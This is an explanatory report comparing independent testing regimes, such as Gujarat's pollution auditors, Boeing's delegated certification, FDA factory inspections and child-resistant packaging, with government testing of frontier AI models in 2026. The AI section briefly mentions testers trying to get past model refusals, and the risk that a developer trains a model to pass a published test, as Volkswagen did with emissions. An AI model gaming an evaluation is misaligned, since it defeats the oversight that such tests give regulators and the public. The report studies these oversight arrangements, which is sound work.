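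Some of the gap may reflect honest readings, because factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, and could have run their filters properly on audit days. But factories under the new arrangement also knew the audit dates, and their excess of compliant readings was only about 5 percentage points. That smaller excess wasn't simply due to better auditors, because some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported fewer compliant readings at the factories that weren't paying them.

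Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because honest reports led factories to clean up only where the reports were likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

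The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant. They think the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations.

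The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every treated factory got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had a separate effect, but there was no randomised comparison to test it. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked their readings, and they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may have been too short for the colleges and auditors to start colluding.

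European device makers also choose and pay their certifiers, and car makers pay the laboratories that test cars for approval. The trial is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt results even when testers can lose their licence for dishonesty. It doesn't show how often this happens in product certification. Gujarat's auditors were competing on price for cheap, routine work, whereas a large certifier has an international reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with a few large firms, but point out that it didn't keep American credit-rating agencies reliable. Product certification is also harder to check by repeating the work. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a week later, but two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a company's quality system is adequate.

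### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's procedures and documents, and did not routinely test the implants. In 2010 French authorities established that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent, so patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

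Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud by examining PIP's delivery notes and invoices. German courts dismissed her claim at first instance and on appeal. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a certifier. In 2017 the EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a maker's business records, but that they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

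*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the ruling confirmed a certifier's role is to protect patients but left national courts to decide whether patients can sue it. Those courts had already disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had heard such cases had not found it liable. French appeal courts later reached conflicting decisions. A certifier therefore couldn't easily predict what a careless audit would cost it.

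Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, certifiers must now visit makers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of the finished devices or samples taken during production. The maker still chooses and pays the certifier.

PIP is weak evidence about the effect of payment, though it is often cited as a failure of paid certification. A government inspector who announced visits and mostly read documents might have missed the silicone too. The system lacked a reliable check on the implants that patients received, whereas NHTSA gets such a check on cars by buying its test cars from dealerships. Payment may still have mattered indirectly, because a certifier that chose to make surprise visits could have lost clients to one that didn't. The higher recall rate for devices approved first in Europe doesn't show whether payment matters either, since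 European rules also demanded less clinical evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft certification involves the maker even more closely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new aircraft designs, but it authorises some Boeing employees to check parts of the company's designs on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software repeatedly, and two new aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

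The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, traces how Boeing and the FAA missed or ignored several warnings:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Investigators found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about the test told the FAA.
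- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.
- In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, the FAA agreed to remove references to MCAS from the manual for flight crews, but the officials who agreed didn't know about the change.

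In some cases, Boeing had not broken an FAA rule. For example, it was not required to disclose the simulator result. But in a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general, a watchdog inside the department, reached similar conclusions without the committee's partisan interest. Its *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangement did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

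The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the inspector general, who still listed two as open in 2026. One of the two calls for updating the rule on certifying changes to older designs. That rule matters because Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each of the makers' employees who acts on its behalf, and makers may not interfere with those employees' work. The law also restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It still allows delegation. Crashes of large airliners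 are too rare for anyone to measure the law's effect on deaths.

The case shows how delegation can prevent important information from reaching a regulator. But the FAA had an excellent safety record for many years while delegating certification work, so the case doesn't show that delegation makes flying more dangerous on average. A regulator without delegates would also need many more engineers, and might know less about the design than the people who built the aircraft.

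### The limits of government testers

The FAA's own staff also faced pressure. The House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents didn't believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. Government inspectors don't have to worry about losing a client, but they may still fear managers who want to please the industry.

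Government testing agencies also need enough staff. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources nearly two years after the second crash. Engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing had to divide their time between certifying aircraft and supervising Boeing's representatives. Engineers who are short of time can delegate more of the certification work, but they then have more delegated work to supervise.

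An agency can charge makers fees to pay for its staff without letting them choose their reviewers. The FDA does this with its user fees, though the deadlines attached to those fees may have hurried some approvals. Public funding has risks too, since a legislature can cut the agency's budget or demand leniency.

A payer may even benefit from honest testing. Insurers fund IIHS, and they save money when people have fewer and milder injuries. IIHS therefore has less reason than a car maker's contractor to give a dangerous car a good rating.

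### Announced and unannounced inspections of drug factories

Even a well-staffed inspectorate needs access to what it inspects. The FDA inspects factories that make drugs for the American market, including many in India and China. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, it inspected American factories without warning but generally told foreign ones in advance. GAO has reported that inspectors abroad might also rely on the factory to provide a translator. Government inspectors who take no money from the maker may therefore still depend on it to understand what its workers tell them.

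The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) mentions unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for an escort in some restricted economic zones. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may also find the factory closed, and a wasted trip costs more when the factory is overseas.

Advance notice of an inspection gives a factory time to clean up, but also to falsify its records. Altaf Lal, who became head of the FDA's India office in 2013, persuaded the agency to try inspections there with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban, quoted on the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2019), describes a January 2014 visit to a factory in northern India. Inspectors suspected that the factory was expecting them on Monday, so they arrived on Sunday. By Eban's account, they found staff backdating documents in the quality-control laboratory.

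The story shows that advance notice can defeat an inspection, but not how often it does. If inspectors make unannounced visits mainly to factories they already distrust, comparing the faults they find in announced and unannounced visits wouldn't answer this. The FDA recognised the problem when it prepared a new trial, which Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes as a controlled, statistically rigorous comparison of the two kinds of inspection. The agency doesn't appear to have published the result.

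The new trial began in India in 2022, after the pandemic delayed it. *In Law360, Attorneys Analyze Developments with Unannounced FDA Inspections of Foreign Facilities* (Ropes & Gray, 2023) describes its extension to China. India and China together have more than a third of the foreign drug factories that supply the United States. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad (Kulkarni, *Ensuring Compliance with Surprise Inspections*, 2025). The announcement came a day after the White House ordered regulatory relief for domestic drug makers, so industrial policy may have influenced the timing as much as safety evidence did.

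The FDA largely stopped visiting factories during the pandemic, which allowed an indirect test of whether inspections matter. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch 2023) describes a study of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which concluded that the pause may have harmed drug quality. This is suggestive, but what inspectors find depends on which factories they visit. If they went to the most worrying ones first when travel resumed, they would have found more problems even if average quality hadn't changed.

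AAM (2026), the American trade association for generic drug makers, says that calls for broad testing of approved drugs and unannounced foreign inspections rest partly on misunderstandings about quality. It also cites the FDA's warning that reports of side effects can't show how often those effects occur, and argues that such reports can't be used to compare the quality of products.

AAM has an obvious interest, but it is right that raw counts of reports are a poor basis for comparison. They depend on how many people take a drug, how ill those people are and whether anyone reports a problem. A drug from an Indian factory could therefore have more reports than an American equivalent without being any worse. A low count also doesn't prove that a factory is well run. Buying medicines from pharmacies and testing them chemically would measure their quality more directly, although it could miss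 occasional bad batches.

### Which kinds of independence have measured effects

Only the combination of changes in Gujarat has a measured effect on both honest reporting and harm. The evidence for surprise visits, testing samples from production and limiting delegation to a maker's staff comes mainly from cases where the lack of these measures seems to have contributed to a failure. Investigators usually look only at failures, so they rarely examine the announced inspections and delegated checks that worked.

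Regulators could measure more of these effects at modest cost. The FDA could randomly choose which foreign factories get advance notice of inspections, then compare the inspection findings and the quality of drugs bought from pharmacies. The European Union could randomly assign certifiers to some makers of a common device and have another laboratory test samples. Until someone runs such trials, there is a good case for separating testers' pay from the makers, but only if someone also checks the testers' work, because the Gujarat trial did not test the separation alone.

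## Mandatory tests of household products and of cars already in use

Some mandatory tests have a much narrower aim than a drug review, such as stopping a three-year-old from opening a bottle of pills. This makes it easier to tell whether they work, because researchers can count the injuries each test should prevent.

### Child-resistant packaging

Since the early 1970s, US rules have required makers to sell many medicines and household chemicals in packaging that young children find hard to open. *Chasing red herrings*, a study of child-resistant vials, quotes the legal definition, under which a package must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults to use properly. A package can meet this definition even if some children can open it.

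US federal regulations set out the test. A tester gives a closed package to each of two children aged 42 to 51 months, in a familiar place such as their nursery school, and asks them to open it. After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how. The children then get five more minutes. If a child hasn't tried using their teeth, the tester tells them they can.

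At least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten minutes. Testers start with a group of 50 children. The package passes if no more than 3 of them open it before the demonstration and no more than 5 open it in total. It fails if 11 or more open it before the demonstration or 15 or more open it in total. Otherwise, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to 200.

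The package must also pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90 percent have to open it within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. The test used adults aged 18 to 45 until the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for household products, changed the age range in *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995). The change matters for children too, because an older person who struggles with a cap may leave it off.

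Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, used a regression on yearly death rates from 1964 to 1992 to estimate how the packaging affected deaths from swallowing these drugs among children under five from 1974 onwards. He found fewer deaths than he would have expected without the packaging. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, reports that large population studies have found reductions of nearly 45 percent in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five.

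CPSC staff estimated in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that child-resistant packaging had prevented about 700 child deaths from poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicines. They allowed for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of these medicines people used. A later CPSC estimate is more than 900.

The economist Kip Viscusi was much less impressed. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he argued that the caps would work only if children's exposure to dangerous products didn't increase. Parents might leave a difficult cap off, or become less careful about where they kept the bottle. This is the behavioural offset that Peltzman proposed for drivers. An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. Suppose that every child who finds an ordinary bottle opens it, that a closed child-resistant cap stops 80 percent of them, and that adults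 leave 30 percent of the caps off. Compared with ordinary bottles, the number of poisonings is then

access × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = access × 0.44

Poisonings fall by 56 percent if children find bottles as often as before, but by only 12 percent if they find them twice as often because parents no longer lock the cabinet.

There is some evidence for the behaviour Viscusi described. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* cites research in which some people left child-impeding closures open, deliberately or not. The 2026 review adds that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances kept in compliant packaging. That share can be high even when the packaging works. If 95 percent of medicines had caps that prevented four out of five poisonings, 79 percent of the remaining poisonings would still involve those caps, because so few medicines would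 be without them.

Aspirin is a poor test of the disagreement because makers limited bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets at almost the same time as the new caps arrived. Between 1972 and 1975, the number of children under five who swallowed aspirin fell by 41 percent and reported deaths fell by 63 percent. Smaller bottles limit the dose, which could explain why deaths fell further than ingestions. Rodgers avoided this problem by studying prescription drugs, and had many more years of data than Viscusi. Better emergency treatment could have saved some of the children in his study, but the caps probably reduced deaths too. Careless parents may have offset part of the benefit, but are unlikely to have offset all of it if deaths fell by close to 45 percent.

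In a broader paper, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), Viscusi found no clear-cut evidence that CPSC's actions as a whole had made products safer. He concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably. A few rules may still have had a large benefit, since national totals could easily hide it.

### Child-resistant cigarette lighters

In the late 1980s, children under five playing with cigarette lighters started about 5,900 house fires a year in the United States, and these fires killed about 170 people a year. Disposable lighters were involved in 97 percent of the fires. A rule that took effect in July 1994 required disposable lighters, and novelty lighters that look like toys, to be hard for children under five to operate.

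The test resembles the one for packaging. According to CPSC's *Requirements for Cigarette Lighters, 16 C.F.R. Part 1210* (2005), children aged 42 to 51 months, about two-thirds of them boys, get an unfueled dummy lighter that makes a sound or gives a signal when a child works it. They have five minutes to try, then see a demonstration and try for five more. The lighter passes if no more than 10 of the first 100 children succeed and fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 succeed, another 100 children try it, and it fails if 31 or more of the 200 succeed. The safety mechanism must also reset itself after each use and last as long as the lighter. The maker arranges the test, certifies the lighter and sends CPSC a report and a sample at least 30 days before distributing it.

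Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, measured what happened to the fires. House fires were becoming less common anyway, as smoke alarms spread and fewer people smoked. Smith and colleagues therefore used fires started by older children, whom the rule was not meant to stop, as a comparison. They asked fire departments to report fires that children had started with cigarette lighters:

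| Age of the child | 1985–87 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 80 fires | 144 fires |
| 5 and over | 33 fires | 154 fires |

The totals rose only because more fires were reported to the second study, so the useful information is in the proportions. The calculation is:

(144/80) / (154/33) = 0.39

After adjusting for the number of children of each age in the population, the ratio is 0.42, so fires started by younger children had fallen by 58 percent relative to those started by older ones, with a plausible range of 38 to 77 percent. Applied to national figures, that reduction implies the rule prevented about 3,300 fires, 660 injuries and 100 deaths in 1998. The estimate for deaths is the least certain, because the later study recorded only 23 deaths from all kinds of lighters.

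Smith and her colleagues worked for CPSC and were evaluating its own rule, but their comparison is simple and anyone can check it. It mainly assumes that nothing else reduced fires started by younger children more than those started by older ones. The new lighters may also have stopped some five-year-olds in the older group from starting fires, in which case the study understates the benefit.

Some children may have switched to other ways of starting fires. By the late 1990s, children under five were causing an estimated 800 house fires a year with long barbecue lighters, which the rule did not yet cover. Including these lighters in the later figures for both age groups lowers the estimated reduction only to about 53 percent. A switch to matches is harder to rule out. The study didn't count fires started with matches, and according to the regulation itself, in the Code of Federal Regulations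 (2012), some users might switch to matches if lighters became harder to use.

The reduction is smaller than one might expect, given that a lighter passes the test only if 85 percent of children fail to operate it. Investigators collected 69 disposable lighters from fires that young children had started. Ten had no child-resistant mechanism, and somebody had disabled the mechanism on 13 of the other 59. Children at home can also practise for much longer than the ten minutes allowed in the test.

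### Laboratory tests of children's products

The lighter rule relies on the maker's own certificate. Congress went further for children's products in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which requires makers and importers to have samples tested by a laboratory that CPSC has accepted. The requirement applies to products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. The tests check compliance with the safety rules that apply to the product, such as limits on lead or a ban on small parts that a toddler could choke on. The company then issues a certificate based on the results. It must repeat the tests at intervals while production continues, and whenever it changes the product in a way that could affect the results.

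No published study appears to link this requirement to fewer injuries. Such a study would be difficult because the same law tightened the limits on lead and led to stricter rules for cribs, so a fall in harm after 2008 could be due to those changes rather than to laboratory testing. Lead also does its damage slowly and rarely appears in injury records. Nobody seems to have compared products tested by an outside laboratory with those that had only the maker's certificate under the same safety rules. The success of the lighter rule shows that a compulsory test can work without an independent laboratory.

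### Yearly inspection of cars

Compulsory inspection of cars in use is much more expensive than testing the design of a lighter, because a mechanic has to examine every car. Many American states have decided that it isn't worth the cost. Of the 32 that had inspection programmes in 1976, 18 have since ended them.

New Jersey stopped its safety inspections in August 2010 to save about $12 million a year. According to Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014), a newspaper found that vehicle malfunctions contributed to about 2 percent of crashes both before and after the change. In *It's No Accident* (2018), Hoagland and Woolley made a more careful comparison using records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015. They assigned each crash to the states where the vehicles were registered, since a New Jersey car with bad brakes may crash in Pennsylvania.

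No other state had the same trend as New Jersey before 2010, so Hoagland and Woolley constructed a "synthetic" New Jersey from states that had kept inspections. For yearly deaths in crashes involving car failure, per head of population, a computer chose the weights that best reproduced New Jersey's earlier record:

synthetic New Jersey = 0.41 × Massachusetts + 0.32 × Virginia + 0.26 × Rhode Island

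Louisiana makes up the remaining 0.5 percent. If inspections had been preventing deaths, the real New Jersey should have done worse than the synthetic one after 2010. The real New Jersey had no significant increase in deaths from car failure, in total road deaths or in the share of fatal crashes that involved car failure.

A real increase could still have gone unnoticed. New Jersey vehicles were in about 650 fatal crashes a year, and car failure contributes to about 3 percent of fatal crashes nationally, which would mean about 20 a year in New Jersey. If ending inspections had raised that number by a fifth, it would have added four crashes a year, no more than the usual random variation. Because cars deteriorate gradually, Hoagland and Woolley also checked for delayed effects of up to five years. Only one of their 20 estimates for car failure was significantly positive, which is what chance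 alone would produce.

Better evidence comes from Norway, where researchers ran a randomised trial in the late 1980s. They assigned about 46,000 cars to yearly inspection for three years, another 46,000 to a single inspection, and 112,000 to none. The inspected cars were in better technical condition, but over four years the three groups had the same accident rates. *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, a French essay on the trial, estimates that the trial could not have detected a difference smaller than about 3 percent. If defects contribute to only 2 or 3 percent of crashes, as the American figures suggest, even perfect inspections might not have produced a detectable difference.

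Norway nevertheless introduced an extensive inspection programme after 1995, under its treaty with the European Union. Researchers later combined accident data from a large insurer with the government's inspection records. Cars with more defects before an inspection had more accidents. Inspections greatly reduced the number of defects, but the accident rate didn't fall.

These findings seem contradictory, but there are several ways in which they could all be true:

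- Owners who neglect their brakes may also drive carelessly. A mechanic can replace the brakes, but the driver stays the same.
- A driver who knows that the tyres are worn may slow down in the rain, then speed up again once they have been replaced.
- Most of the defects that a mechanic finds may be too minor to cause a crash.

The data don't show which of these matters most. Some studies did find benefits from inspection. One compared accident rates by time since a car's last inspection and found an immediate benefit that then faded. Older American studies more often found that inspection helped, perhaps because cars were less reliable then. Elvik (2022) found that more technical inspections of heavy vehicles in Norway were associated with fewer accidents. The comparison wasn't randomised, but inspection may well do more good for trucks, because they cover far more miles than family cars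 and need much better brakes.

### Randomised inspections of workplaces

The best evidence that government inspections can prevent injuries comes from workplaces. California's safety regulator chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival.

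The same team later studied a much larger federal programme and found a smaller effect. From 2001 to 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces. Those chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the three years after it.

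OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it had chosen, so an inspection prevented about 4 percent of injuries, or 0.8 injuries. At $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each injury avoided. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the comparison group during the following three years, which would make the effect look smaller. The two studies counted different injuries, but the larger one is probably the better guide to what such programmes achieve, because small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it.

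Both studies offer little evidence about testing products before sale. A workplace inspector visits the place where people get hurt, can order the employer to fix a hazard, and may come back, whereas a product tester examines a sample and has no control over how buyers use the rest. Employers in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come, so the trials measure the effect of a visit but not the effect of the threat of one, which may influence every employer.

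### Why some of these rules worked

The size of the problem that a test addresses seems to matter more than how realistic the test is. A yearly inspection examines the actual car its owner drives, whereas the test for disposable lighters uses dummy lighters with no fuel. But disposable lighters were involved in nearly all the fires that the lighter rule was meant to prevent, while vehicle defects contribute to only a few percent of crashes. If defects contribute to 3 percent of crashes, an inspection that prevented half of those crashes would reduce the total by about 1.5 percent.

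Realistic tests still help when the hazard is large enough. The lighter and packaging tests give children of about the right age the task that leads to the injury, so a maker can't easily pass without making the product harder for a child to use. The adult panel also makes people less likely to defeat a safe package by leaving it open.

But even a rule with a specific target may fail. Many governments now require that cigarettes be designed to go out when nobody is smoking them. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents*, an Australian study, cites several papers that found fewer fires or deaths, but also an analysis of all 50 US states that found no significant effect on deaths from fires caused by cigarettes.

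## How governments test frontier AI models

The rule on cigarette lighters dealt with fires that officials had already counted, whereas government tests of frontier AI models deal mostly with harms that have not yet happened on a large scale, such as an amateur using a model to make a biological weapon. Some tests measure what a model could help a person do. For these, testers need a version with reduced safeguards, because refusals could otherwise hide what the model can do. In other tests, they check whether the safeguards work by trying to get past the model's refusals and the software that blocks dangerous answers.

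These were the main arrangements in force in early December 2026:

| Tester | Compulsory? | Published results? | Power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | Not since June 2026 | No |
| US government, under the White House framework for hacking tests | No | No, and the framework is secret too | None on paper, but the terms are secret |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Some | No |
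| European Commission | Yes | Not as a rule | Yes, within the European Union |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Developers have no say, because the tests are covert | Yes, without saying which model did what | No, it tests models already on sale |

### The American testing centre

CAISI is a small unit of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It mainly evaluates whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Meta was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer now took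 part.

By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, or how many were early enough for a developer to change the model before release.

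Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so an administration can change its work at short notice. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article relied on unnamed sources, but later reporting supports it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación from November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The Journal's sources said CAISI was still testing models internally, so developers may still hear about their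 own models even though outsiders can learn less.

The Associated Press reported that the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that it still had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

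Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Both are possible, but outsiders would find it hard to detect interference while the centre publishes nothing. In the Boeing case, Congress needed internal records obtained by investigators to show that managers had overruled the FAA's experts.

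### A secret framework for hacking tests

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline. But the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

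The Next Web reported that the framework uses classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds, and that the government gets 30 days to examine a model before release. It argued that together these amount to "a de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly challenge. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public won't learn which companies are covered, what the criteria are or how the government reaches its conclusions.

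Governments have two good reasons to keep the test questions secret, though neither justifies concealing which models they tested or whether those models passed. A developer could train a model to do well on a published hacking test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise a published exhaust test. Publishing the exact tasks might also help attackers.

The word "voluntary" also doesn't fully describe the government's influence. Earlier in 2026, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It isn't clear whether a test result led to that decision. If one did, the government has already used testing to restrict a release, without a public standard for the company to meet.

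The administration has also asked developers to supervise themselves. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors under the arrangement that produced so many false readings.

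### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, far more than CAISI. But the leading developers are American, and they voluntarily let the institute test their models. This arrangement partly broke down in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

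Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If so, presumably either the institute got GPT-6 Astra only after American officials had tested it, or OpenAI did not follow the policy.

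The administration soon changed course. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

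NHTSA and IIHS buy their test cars from dealers, so a car maker can't refuse to take part. An AI tester can also buy access to a released model, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or one with reduced safeguards.

### Legal duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone furthest in making testing compulsory. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties.

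The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), it can also ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. Mills dates these powers to August 2025, when the developers' duties began. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

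A developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's agreement, so the system is closer to the self-certification of American cars than to pre-market approval. The Commission's legal powers don't show how many models it will check.

American states have so far concentrated on disclosure. Tam, in *United States*, summarises the laws:

- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
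- New York's RAISE Act, its own law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028.

An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a developer had followed its procedures without learning whether the model was dangerous. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's procedures without discovering the industrial silicone in its breast implants. How much auditors learn in Illinois will depend on what the state requires them to examine.

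Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require audits or tests before release. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Changes after government findings

Most of what the public knows about how AI models have been changed in response to test results comes from the developers. By contrast, anyone can look up the crash-test results that led car makers to redesign their vehicles.

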